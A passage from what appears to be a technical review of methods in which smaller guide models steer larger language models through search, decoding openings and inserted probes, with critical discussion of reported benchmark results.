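| GPT-3.5 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

(N is 16 for the 7B and 8B targets and 4 for the others, matching the number of samples used in the search.)

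The Tulu guide is weaker than every target, yet searching with it raises every target's win rate. This is clearer evidence that a weak guide can help a stronger model than most of the ThinkLogit results are. A model that writes mediocre answers can apparently still be used to pick the drafts from a better model that people would prefer, or at least the ones GPT-4 Turbo would rate higher. Beam search with the target's own probabilities instead of a guide made almost no difference, so the improvement depends on the guide's scores.

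How much the chunk-by-chunk search adds depends on the guide. Averaged over the five targets, choosing among complete answers gives about two thirds of the search's gain when Zephyr is the guide, but only a third with Tulu. The experiments included no tasks with checkable answers, and Zhou and colleagues left open whether the method would help with reasoning or programming.

### Tree search

Beam search can't return to a partial answer once it has discarded it. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps every partial answer in a tree and can go back to a neglected branch. In each round, the program follows the tree down to a promising end point, has the target extend it in several ways, and scores the extensions with the same difference in log-probabilities. It then gives each earlier point on the path the best score found below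 it.

When the program chooses among branches, it adds a bonus for those it has rarely visited. The bonus is larger if the target model assigns the branch a high probability or if the target's prediction at that point was uncertain. Computing the bonus requires the target's token probabilities, so unlike beam search, this method doesn't work with models that output only text.

Llama 3 8B's summaries scored 1.57 without guidance. With GPT-2 as the guide, they scored 1.89 using chunk-level beam search and 2.19 using tree search. But when a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama models guided instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, beam search did better than tree search under both of the reward models used as judges.

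In some of Ding and colleagues' results, the guide also made the target worse. On summaries, chunk-level beam search lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's score from 2.14 to 1.33, although tree search raised it to 2.78. The GPT-2 guide scored only 0.12 on this task.

### Steering only where the target is uncertain

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to adjusting individual tokens, but only at selected points in the answer. The guide is a value model, which predicts from an unfinished answer how good the finished one will be. At each selected point, it scores the target's ten most probable next tokens, and the program multiplies each token's probability by exp(β × value), where β sets the strength of the adjustment.

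The program selects points by entropy, a measure of how evenly the target spreads its probability over possible tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 and three give 1.10. The best threshold was usually around 1, so the program uses the guide when the target is about as uncertain as it would be with three equally likely tokens. Choosing points at random worked less well. Steering only the opening of the answer worked to some extent for safety, but not for general helpfulness.

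The best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering about 20% matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. On AlpacaEval requests, a reward model scored the responses of the base version of Qwen3-4B at 2.39 without steering, 9.70 with every token steered and 11.07 with sparse steering. On harmful requests, sparse steering scored slightly lower than steering every token (15.45 against 15.95). Hu and colleagues say that steering too many tokens worsens results because the value model's scores are noisy and can override choices the target model was already confident about.

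Those figures come from value models of the same size as the target. Hu and colleagues also used a 4-billion-parameter value model to guide targets of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter one to guide a target of 8 billion. They report that the steering still worked well, often with an even smaller share of tokens steered. But the value models were trained on ratings from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is as large as two of these three targets. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a small value model could guide a larger target if its training ratings also came from a small model.

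### Guiding mathematical reasoning

Preference tests are more forgiving than mathematics problems because many different answers can satisfy a judge. A mathematics problem has one right answer, which a convincing chain of thought can still miss. Two common kinds of scorer for mathematics are process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, and value models, which estimate the chance that an unfinished solution will end in the right answer.

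In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters and used it to guide reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion. To make the training data, they collected solutions to about 45,000 problems from models of four sizes, cut each solution at random points and had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model continue from each cut. They labelled each completion as correct, incorrect or unfinished, and the value model learned to predict this label from the text so far.

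The search works in blocks of 4,096 tokens. The target generates two continuations of each partial solution, and the program keeps the best-scoring half of the candidates. For larger budgets, it runs several searches in parallel. At the end, the program picks the answer by a vote among the surviving solutions, weighted by their value scores.

In the comparison below, majority voting uses the same number of generations as the search, 128 for the 7B target and 64 for the 14B target. Scoring adds less than 1% to the computation. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. Each contest contributes 30 problems.

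| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B target, majority vote | 77.1 | 56.5 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 50.5 |
| 7B target, guided search | 82.2 | 59.4 | 42.8 | 41.1 | 56.4 |
| 14B target, majority vote | 80.6 | 67.0 | 40.6 | 50.1 | 59.6 |
| 14B target, guided search | 86.7 | 59.6 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 61.0 |

The 7B target gains 5.9 points on average and improves on every contest, which is good evidence that a much smaller model can improve a larger one's reasoning at equal compute. For the 14B target, the mean gain is only 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9 on each mean, and the guided system scores more than 7 points lower on AIME 2025.

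The final vote also contributes to these gains. When the target was a 1.5-billion-parameter model, majority voting scored 39.7%, voting weighted by the value model 43.2% and guided search 45.7%, so weighting the vote accounted for more than half the improvement. The comparison for the larger targets uses unweighted voting, so it doesn't separate the effect of search from that of weighting. Wang and colleagues showed that choosing blocks by value beats choosing them at random when both methods end with the same weighted vote, so the search itself helps.

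They suggest that the gain shrinks because the 14B target's reasoning looks less like the text the value model was trained on. It may also shrink because the value model predicts whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model would finish correctly, not whether the 14B target would. Suppose one partial solution uses an advanced method that the target would complete correctly 80% of the time and the small model 10%. Another uses an elementary method, with chances of 50% and 40%. A perfectly trained value model would score the second higher, and the search would discard the solution that the target was more likely to finish correctly. Wang and colleagues also removed the problems on which all 56 of the small model's completions failed, about a tenth of the total, so the value model never trained on the hardest ones.

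A larger scorer isn't necessarily better. The 1.5-billion-parameter target scored 40.2% or 41.6% when guided by either of two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, compared with 45.7% when guided by the smaller value model. Wang and colleagues think the larger models were poorly suited to long chains of thought. Their own value model was trained on millions of long solutions checked against known answers. Relying on known answers is fine if the aim is to save money, but it makes the result less relevant to oversight, where nobody may know the answers.

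### How search exploits a scorer's errors

Any procedure that picks the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick one that the scorer has overrated. If 16 continuations are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve, the winner's score will be too high by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. The next round starts from that text, so a flaw that the scorer doesn't detect may carry through to the final answer. Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that one of them has such a flaw. Researchers call this exploiting the scorer.

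The scorer can also underrate good work. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes cases in which the scorer ranks every valid partial solution low and the search drops them all. Guided search did better with few samples, but repeated sampling overtook it as the number of samples grew because it never discards an unfinished solution.

These losses accumulate with each round of selection. If every round has a 5% chance of eliminating all the sound partial solutions, 86% of problems still have one after three rounds, but only 21% do after 30. This may be why Wang and colleagues got the best results with blocks of 4,096 tokens and lower accuracy with shorter ones. At that length, a typical solution of about 11,000 tokens goes through about three rounds.

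Cinquin and Pleiss (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested tree search with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the process reward model developed for it. The search used more compute than best-of-N and gave no statistically significant improvement. The reward model's scores became less reliable deeper into a solution and on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The study used only 23 problems, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and its reward model wasn't a small model guiding a larger one. But tree search depends on scores for partial solutions, which is where they found the reward model weakest.

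Voting at the end offers some protection, because one overrated solution can't decide the answer by itself. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, search beat selection among complete solutions when it ended in a weighted vote, but not when the program took the top-scoring solution. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an AI agent that answers research questions by searching documents. Weighted voting did better than plain voting, and taking the best-scored answer did worse than combining answers.

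But voting can't recover a solution that the search has already discarded. For stronger targets, Wang and colleagues recommend training a new value model on solutions from similarly capable models, which again requires problems with known answers.

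## Weak-to-strong decoding, in which the smaller model writes the opening

Weak-to-strong search can only choose among passages that the target writes. A guide that writes some of the text can start the target on an answer that it would rarely begin alone. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) call their version of this Weak-to-Strong Decoding. A small model trained for helpful and harmless conversation writes the first k tokens, and a large base model continues from there. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may have the information needed to answer a question without replying the way a user would want.

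### Does a good opening help?

Song and colleagues first took more than 700 prompts, each with a good response, and kept the first 100 tokens of each response. The base models wrote nine other openings for every prompt. The good openings ranked only in the middle of the ten by the probability the base model assigned them, but the full responses that continued from them tended to get high scores from a reward model. So a base model can continue a good opening well even though it is unlikely to write one.

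This evidence is weaker than it looks because the reward model scored the whole response, including the borrowed opening, and the same reward model had selected the good responses. Song and colleagues also found that the base model could predict the rest of a good response more easily when given more of it, with the biggest change near the start. But most text becomes more predictable with more context, and they measured this only on good responses.

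### The rule for handing over

The guide drafts up to 512 tokens. The target reads the draft and computes the probability p(i) that it would itself have given to each token i. The program then takes the geometric mean over a window of w tokens:

c(i) = [p(i−w+1) × … × p(i)]^(1/w)

The target takes over at the first token k for which c(k) is at least γ. By default, w is 6 and γ is 0.8. If five of the six tokens each have a probability of 0.95, the sixth token's probability can be as low as 0.34, so one unlikely token needn't delay the switch.

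The rule measures how predictable the draft is, not whether it is correct. Song and colleagues examined 100 answers and found that 57% of the switches came during a detailed answer, such as a structured list, and 33% came while the guide was still analysing the question. They conclude that the target takes over once it has picked up the style.

### Results

The guide, Pilot-3B, is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with further preference training. Besides AlpacaEval 2.0, the tests included GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic word problems) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks).

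| System | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide alone | 43.8 | 77.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 70B alone | 2.5 | 82.2 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3 70B with the guide's opening | 20.1 | 82.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 2.5 | 82.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with the guide's opening | 23.7 | 82.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B alone | 3.3 | 82.6 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B with the guide's opening | 23.3 | 85.5 | 65.9 |

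The targets improve greatly on AlpacaEval, but the guide alone scores about twice as high as any of the combinations. Even before its preference training, the 3-billion-parameter guide scored 20.0% alone, about the same as the trained guide combined with Llama 3 70B. A stricter rule for handing over to the target also raised the AlpacaEval score, as one would expect if the guide's text is better on this test and a stricter rule makes the guide write more. Song and colleagues say that the guide couldn't handle the task as well as the base model by itself, but their AlpacaEval figures contradict this.

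Some of the improvement is possible without the smaller model. Putting a fixed set of example answers in the prompt raised Llama 3 70B's score on AlpacaEval to 7.8%. On a separate test of harmlessness and helpfulness, the examples raised its win rate from 60.4% to 87.4%, while openings written by the smaller model raised it to 96.5%.

Weak-to-strong decoding does not lower the targets' scores on mathematics or programming, even though the guide is weaker than all three targets in both. The gains on HumanEval are two to five problems. The largest gain on GSM8K, for Gemma 2 27B, is about 40 problems out of 1,300. The target takes over earlier on GSM8K than on AlpacaEval, which limits how much of the guide's arithmetic gets into the answer.

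It also limits how much the guide can help. As the target, Gemma 2 2B solves 33.6% of GSM8K alone and only 39.1% with the guide's openings, although the guide itself solves 77.3%. The target seems to gain the guide's manner of answering but very little of its mathematical ability.

### Borrowing a few words at a time

In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), the small model contributes throughout the answer. It supplies the next word whenever the large model's most probable next token has a probability below 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the model family. The small model writes about 10% of the text, mostly phrases that set the tone or structure, such as "So, let's".

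With this method, the two models together often score higher than either does alone. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, the base version of Gemma 2 27B scores 6.7%, its 2-billion-parameter guide scores 4.7%, and the two together score 86.0%. The guide scores too low on its own to be supplying the answers. More likely, its words lead the target to work through the problem in steps, which the target could already do.

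With the same pair on GSM8K, the target scores 6.7% alone, the guide scores 63.8% alone, and the two together score 74.6%. But in Song and colleagues' experiments, this target scored 82.6% without a guide because the prompt included four worked examples. The 6.7% mostly reflects a base model's trouble following instructions without examples, so there was more room to improve the target's format than its mathematics.

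The opening also affects models that already reason at length. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced the first word of a small Qwen model's reasoning, "Okay" or "Alright", with "To". The remaining reasoning became about 12% shorter, from 3,554 to 3,141 tokens, while accuracy went from 64.7% to 64.9%.

### When the guide writes the whole rationale

In *Can Small Language Models Help Large Language Models Reason Better?* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the guide writes the entire chain of thought instead of just the opening. This guide has only 80 million parameters, and it reads a question and some supporting paragraphs before writing the rationale. A frozen target with 11 billion parameters then reads the rationale and gives the answer. Lee and colleagues trained the guide on rationales written by the target, after removing those that led to wrong answers. They also trained some versions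 with reinforcement learning, rewarding qualities such as relevance and logic.

The questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. These are the percentages of answers that exactly match the correct one:

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Target answers directly | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Target writes its own rationale | 48.3 | 40.0 |
| Target writes ten rationales and votes | 50.3 | 47.1 |
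| Guide writes the rationale | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| Guide writes ten rationales and the target's answers are put to a vote | 51.3 | 52.4 |

The target does clearly better with the guide's rationales than with its own, which often repeated sentences from the paragraphs and never reached an answer. But the guide's rationales are barely better than no rationale. The target was an older model that reasoned poorly in writing, so the guide mainly recovered performance that the target had lost through chain-of-thought prompting.

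Even the small advantage over direct answering may come from how Lee and colleagues built the test. For each dataset, they chose 1,000 questions that the target had answered correctly when asked directly and 1,000 that it had got wrong. Suppose direct answering gets 700 of 1,000 ordinary questions right, and another method also gets 700, losing 30 of those and gaining 30 others. It loses 4.3% of the questions that direct answering gets right and gains 10% of the rest. On the balanced test it would score 52.9% against 50%, despite being no more accurate. (If direct answering got fewer than half of ordinary questions right, the bias would go the other way.)

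Better-looking rationales didn't help either. When Lee and colleagues sampled several and kept the one that scored highest for quality, accuracy fell slightly.

### Weak solutions as examples

The guide's solutions can also go into the prompt as examples, with the target writing its own solution from the beginning. *Weak-to-Strong In-Context Optimization of Language Model Reasoning*, a 2024 workshop paper, uses three copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, each trained to reason with a different degree of efficiency, measured by the number of steps. All three copies answer each question, and the target, Llama 3.1 405B, is meant to infer from their answers what a still better one would look like. The paper reports an improvement on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. However, the examples are graded by the length of their reasoning, so they show the target how to be concise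 but not necessarily how to be correct.

In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) measured what weak solutions contribute by themselves. They collected wrong answers from Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and put them in Qwen2.5-72B's prompt as examples. The larger model averaged 57.3% on four mathematics benchmarks with these wrong answers, compared with 56.8% with five correct examples. It averaged 59.9% when each wrong answer came with a critique and the examples matched the mistakes that the small models made most often.

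GPT-4o-mini wrote those critiques, so much of the useful text came from a more capable model than the guides. The small models did show which mistakes to warn about. Their common errors ranked in nearly the same order as the target's (a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.46 for small models from the Llama family). The full method about matched voting over five samples (59.2% against 59.0% on five benchmarks) but needed only one answer from the target.

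### A small model's plan inside a large model's reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on easy problems. *Thought Manipulation* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tries to shorten a large target model's reasoning by having a small model, the guide, do some of it. The guide lists the key points for solving a problem, without calculations or a final answer. The program puts this list where the target's private reasoning would normally go and marks the reasoning as finished. The guide can instead flag a problem as too hard, and the target then reasons as usual.

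With Qwen2.5-7B as the guide, accuracy and average length in tokens changed as follows:

| Test | QwQ-32B alone | QwQ-32B with key points | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B alone | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with key points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 (13,661) | 70.0 (13,101) | 68.9 (9,915) | 54.3 (7,985) |
| GSM8K | 95.3 (1,791) | 94.0 (1,075) | 88.3 (439) | 86.8 (292) |
| MATH-500 | 88.5 (4,537) | 86.0 (3,526) | 84.0 (2,973) | 79.4 (2,170) |
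| LiveBench coding | 66.7 (6,840) | 62.2 (4,409) | 60.2 (6,777) | 41.7 (528) |

With QwQ-32B, the method saves 40% of the tokens on GSM8K but lowers accuracy by 1.3 points. On coding, it saves 36% and lowers accuracy by 4.5 points. The other target, a distilled model, loses far more accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to training. QwQ, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, often resumes reasoning after reading the key points, especially on harder problems. The distilled model learned by imitating another model's solutions and almost always answers without reasoning further.

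The option to decline also protects the targets. A 3-billion-parameter guide wrote only 11 tokens per AIME problem on average, so it must have declined most of them, and QwQ's score stayed at 70.0%. Qwen-Max, a much stronger guide, wrote 568 tokens per problem. With its guidance, QwQ's score fell to 60.0% and the distilled model's to 21.1%. Liu and colleagues think that the more detailed plans contained errors or clashed with the targets' own approach.

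None of these comparisons tests a plan written by the guide against one written by the target. This control matters because *Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (2025) found that a large commercial model improved from 73.8% to 76.2% when it wrote its own plan first.

### Why tone is safer to borrow than an argument

An opening that starts a line of argument rules out some answers, whereas a friendly first sentence or a numbered list is compatible with almost any correct answer. If the argument is wrong, the target model has to detect the error and abandon the argument.

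Suppose a target solves 70% of problems alone, 90% when the guide gives it a sound approach, and 20% when the approach is unsound. The guide must then choose a sound approach more than 71% of the time to break even, which is a demanding requirement for a weaker model. If the target recovers often enough to solve 50% of problems after an unsound approach, the break-even point falls to 50%. This may be why QwQ, which tends to reconsider its approach, loses less than the distilled model.

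Models often fail to recover from another model's mistakes. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) gave a model arithmetic problems along with reasoning that had led another model to a wrong answer. When both models came from the same family, the model gave the same wrong answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 12.8% when it saw only the question. The rate was 31.8% when it saw just the part of the reasoning that the paper's method certified as reliable.

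The position and completeness of the borrowed text matter too. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step of a chain of thought affects the conclusion more than any other step. A full rationale also includes a conclusion, which the target can copy. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), models answering from documents relied mainly on the last line of the reasoning they were given, and often did so even when it contradicted the documents.

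Even a correct argument may not help much. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) selected problems that a target model solved at most once in eight attempts, and started the target's reasoning with part of a correct solution from a stronger model. On the mathematics problems that were this hard for all ten targets, no target solved more than 9.2%. The stronger models were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B, and a weaker model would presumably help less.

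## Spectral Orthogonal Exploration, in which the smaller model supplies short probes

A guide can also supply just a few words partway through the target's reasoning. In *Student Guides Teacher*, Wang and colleagues take a problem the target answered incorrectly, go back to an earlier point in its reasoning, insert an eight-token probe from the guide and let the target continue. They call this method Spectral Orthogonal Exploration. The main guide, Gemma-3-4B, is about as large as the target, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but much worse at mathematics. Wang and colleagues argue that a probe helps because it differs from what the target would have written, not because it contains knowledge the target lacks.

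### The hypothesis that failing reasoning narrows

A model represents each token as a hidden state, a list of numbers that it computes from the text so far. For Qwen3-4B the list has 2,560 numbers, so each hidden state is a point in a 2,560-dimensional space. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that when a model becomes overconfident in a wrong line of reasoning, its hidden states start to vary in only a few directions of this space. Sampling more text then produces new wordings of the same mistake.

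They measure the narrowing by effective rank. A program takes the hidden states of the latest 64 tokens, computes their covariance matrix and finds the share of the variance, p(j), that lies along each principal direction j. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p(j) log p(j))

If four directions have equal shares of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

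The effective rank fell over the course of an answer in all four groups that Wang and colleagues compared:

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 27.0% | 13.1% |
| Short | 19.7% | 4.8% |

Wrong answers narrowed 14 or 15 percentage points more than correct ones at both lengths, so length alone can't explain the difference. But even the long wrong answers kept nearly three quarters of their effective rank, which is hard to call a collapse. The paper also compares the effective rank with the full 2,560 dimensions. This comparison means little, because 64 points can vary in at most 63 directions around their mean, however good the reasoning is.

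The narrowing could also be a result of failure rather than its cause. When a model goes in circles, its repeated text produces similar hidden states. An early version of the paper called reasoning collapse "mathematically equivalent" to a collapse in rank. The published abstract from Wang and colleagues more cautiously describes failed reasoning as "often associated with" this narrowing.

Other studies give the hypothesis mixed support. *RankGuide* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and, using a different measure of rank, found lower ranks in the incorrect ones. However, it recorded the lowest rank each answer reached, and a longer answer has more chances to reach a low value. *LoRi* (2026) found the opposite association when fine-tuning a small model on programming. As the model's accuracy rose, the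 number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in its hidden states fell from 293 to 85.

Failed reasoning can also contain more useful information than the word "collapse" suggests. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had two models solve grade-school word problems step by step. They then copied single hidden states from this reasoning into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. For over 99% of problems, at least one copied state led to the right answer, including nearly all the problems on which the original reasoning had failed. This measure is generous because each problem allowed a great many attempts, but random vectors of the same size reproduced only 20.7% of the successes. Copies from failed reasoning worked less often than copies from correct reasoning, so the useful information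 was sparser in failed reasoning.

Signs of failure can also appear well before any gradual narrowing. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a classifier given a model's hidden state at the first reasoning step predicted whether the answer would be wrong almost as well as one given the whole chain of thought.

### What the proofs establish

Wang and colleagues offer two proofs to explain why a model would stay in a narrow subspace. The first concerns an attention head, the part of a model that combines information from earlier tokens. The head transforms the earlier hidden states with a matrix and outputs a weighted average of the results. If those states all lie in a subspace S, the output must lie in the transformed version of S. This is correct, but the transformed subspace can differ greatly from S. If S is a horizontal line and the matrix rotates everything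 by 90 degrees, the output is vertical, which is the kind of new direction the proof is meant to rule out.

A model also has layers that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and these can raise the rank. For example, the numbers −1, 0 and 1 lie on a line. A layer that computes max(0, x) and max(0, −x) for each of them produces the points (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which form a triangle, so the rank rises from one to two. Wang and colleagues argue that such layers can't restore lost dimensions either, just as a sheet of paper stays two-dimensional when crumpled. But effective rank measures the directions in which points vary, and the points of a crumpled sheet vary in three directions.

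The second proof uses a general fact about matrices. If H contains the hidden states and A the attention weights, then

rank(AH) ≤ min(rank(A), rank(H))

This sets an upper limit on the rank after one attention step, but it doesn't show that the rank falls as reasoning continues. The published version claims only that the effect "can contribute to" the narrowing. Neither proof accounts for the tokens the model samples, each of which adds its own vector to the context.

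Wang and colleagues also point out that adding a vector from outside a subspace increases the rank by one. A string of nonsense can do the same, so this can't explain why a sensible probe would lead to a correct answer. They accept that a higher rank doesn't guarantee better reasoning. The theory is a reason to try unusual probes, but only experiments can show whether they work.

### Choosing a probe

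The procedure runs as follows:

1. The target answers the problem by greedy decoding. If the answer is wrong, a program cuts the reasoning at the start of selected steps, which leaves several unfinished solutions.
2. At each cut, the target samples several short continuations, called look-aheads. The paper's worked example uses eight. The program represents each as a single hidden state and subtracts their mean.
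3. The program finds the main directions in which the look-aheads differ from one another.
4. The guide writes eight candidate probes of eight tokens each. The target reads them, which gives a hidden state for each candidate.
5. The program scores the candidates by how far they point away from the main directions, and inserts the one with the highest score.
6. The target resumes from the altered text, sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

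Step 3 would ordinarily mean working with a covariance matrix of 2,560 rows and columns. A standard shortcut avoids this. Let H be the matrix whose eight columns are the centred hidden states, and compute the Gram matrix G = HᵀH, which has only eight rows and columns. If v is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then Gv = λv. Multiplying both sides by H gives

HHᵀ(Hv) = λ(Hv)

so Hv is an eigenvector of HHᵀ, which is the large covariance matrix apart from a constant. Dividing Hv by √λ gives it a length of one. Because the program has subtracted the mean, eight look-aheads yield at most seven directions.

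For the score, let z be a candidate's hidden state, μ the mean of the look-aheads, and P the projection onto the main directions. The orthogonality score is

score = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖ / ‖z − μ‖

The score ranges from 0, for a candidate that lies entirely within the main directions, to 1, for one at right angles to all of them. For example, suppose the only main direction is (1, 0, 0) and z − μ is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Removing the part along the main direction leaves (0, 4, 0), which has length 4, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

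Wang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a geometry problem about a triangle. At the first cut, all eight look-aheads begin with "Understand", and five of them are identical: "Understand the configuration. We have triangle". The guide's candidates are more varied:

| Candidate probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Let A(x₁). | 0.9844 |
| Let A = (0. | 0.9802 |
| Let A = (0, 0). | 0.9801 |
| Since AD = 4, ... | 0.9724 |
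| We know AB = AD+. | 0.9643 |
| Find AE, AB, AC. | 0.9403 |
| We are given the lengths AD. | 0.8500 |
| First, let's find the | 0.7196 |

The top three candidates all propose giving the points coordinates, which turns a geometry problem into algebra. This is a change of approach, because the target had been about to restate the configuration. The most generic candidate has the lowest score. In this example the score works as Wang and colleagues intend, although the highest scores are close together.

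### Why a high score is easy to get

The guide's probes had high orthogonality scores across the benchmarks, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that the guide's text reaches directions that the target neglects. But in a space of 2,560 dimensions, nearly every vector is almost at right angles to any given subspace of seven dimensions or fewer. A seven-dimensional subspace contains on average 7/2,560, or about 0.3%, of a random vector's squared length, so the typical score is √(1 − 0.003), or about 0.999. This is higher than any candidate's score in the geometry problem. A score of 0.98 is therefore not evidence by itself that a probe is unusual.

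Differences in score can still indicate how closely each candidate resembles the target's own continuations, because hidden states aren't random vectors. They share a good deal of structure, which is why some candidates score as low as 0.72. But the score doesn't measure whether a candidate is sensible, so a program that searched all possible eight-token strings for the highest score might well choose gibberish. The guide prevents this by proposing only text that it rates as plausible.

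The target's own text might also score highly. If its possible continuations varied equally in 100 directions, eight look-aheads could reveal only seven of them. A ninth look-ahead from the target would then have about 93% of its squared length outside the measured subspace and would score about 0.96. Scoring extra look-aheads from the target would show how much of the guide's high scores is due to the guide being a different model and how much is due to the small number of samples.

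### Results on problems the target first got wrong

The main experiment covers only problems on which the target's greedy answer was wrong. Besides AIME and MATH-500, Wang and colleagues used OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, and the hardest problems from a similar set called Omni-Math. These are the pass@16 scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | With chosen probes |
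|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.5 | 76.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.3 | 70.6 |
| MATH-500 | 33.7 | 45.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 11.7 | 15.5 |
| Omni-Math (hard) | 14.5 | 20.8 |
| Mean | 26.7 | 45.9 |

The mean gives each benchmark equal weight, whatever its size. The AIME percentages imply that the tests used 13 problems from 2024 and 17 from 2025. The target's greedy scores would leave about 15 and 20 failures, so a few problems seem to be missing. These 30 problems account for more than three quarters of the rise in the mean. On the other three benchmarks, the gain is smaller but consistent, with the mean rising from 20.0% to 27.4%.

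On AIME 2025, ordinary sampling solves 6 of the 17 problems, and the chosen probes solve 12. When Wang and colleagues repeated this comparison with three random seeds, ordinary sampling solved 5, 7 and 6 problems, while the probes solved 11, 12 and 12. The gap is large and stable enough that the complete procedure very probably helps on these problems.

With the probes, the larger model's attempts seem to succeed more often as well as vary more. Greater variety alone can raise pass@16. Wang and colleagues counted the correct solutions each method found for a given amount of generation. When they left out only exact duplicates, the probes produced about four times as many as ordinary sampling on both AIME sets. Part of this gain could come from guided attempts using fewer tokens, since they start partway through a solution.

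Gains were smaller in the preliminary tests outside mathematics. Accuracy on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose from 56.2% to 58.7%. On HumanEvalPlus, a stricter version of the HumanEval programming tasks, it rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, which would be consistent with a rise from three to five problems out of 30. Wang and colleagues also tested other pairs of models, including larger targets, but describe their study as centred on mathematics.

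### How much the selection adds

In one ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributed, Wang and colleagues inserted one of the guide's candidates at random and ignored the scores. On AIME 2025, this solved 10 of the 17 problems:

| Method | AIME 2024 (of 13) | AIME 2025 (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 5 | 6 |
| Random probe from the guide | – | 10 |
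| Process-reward baseline | 9 | 10 |
| Probe with the highest score | 10 | 12 |

Four of the six extra problems therefore don't depend on the orthogonality score. The paper concludes that the selection identifies better directions than random choice, but the evidence for this is a difference of two problems. Even if the chosen probes solved the same ten problems as the random ones and two more, the chosen probes would get both extra problems by luck alone a quarter of the time. The baseline that uses a process reward model is just as close, one problem behind on the first test and two on the second. These results support inserting probes, but they can't establish that the orthogonality score is a good way to choose them.

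The experiments also don't show whether the inserted text has to come from another model. None of the controls inserts eight tokens from the target, although the look-aheads already provide suitable text. The target might write "Let A = (0, 0)" itself if it sampled at a higher temperature or were asked to try a different approach.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from going back to an earlier point in the reasoning. One part of the paper describes the baseline as standard sampling, which would mean starting each attempt from the problem statement. An appendix describes it as sampling repeatedly "from the same collapsed trajectory". If the attempts started afresh, no control tests the effect of cutting the failed reasoning and continuing without a probe. If they continued from the failed reasoning, the baseline may be weaker than ordinary sampling, since a fresh start avoids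 any earlier mistakes. A complete comparison needs both baselines, along with probes from the target.

Research on other models gives reason to take these controls seriously, because it shows that a few fixed tokens can greatly improve a model's answers without a second model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. They chose among openings that the model was likely to produce, and kept the one after which its sampled answers agreed most. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", which raised its pass@1 on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. An instruction-tuned model like Qwen3-4B-Instruct has less to gain from such a cue than a base model does.

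The same study suggests that such words work because the model saw them at the start of worked reasoning during training. When researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data and retrained the model, accuracy when the answer began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. A probe may likewise work because of what usually follows such words in the target's training data, and its direction in the space of hidden states may be incidental.

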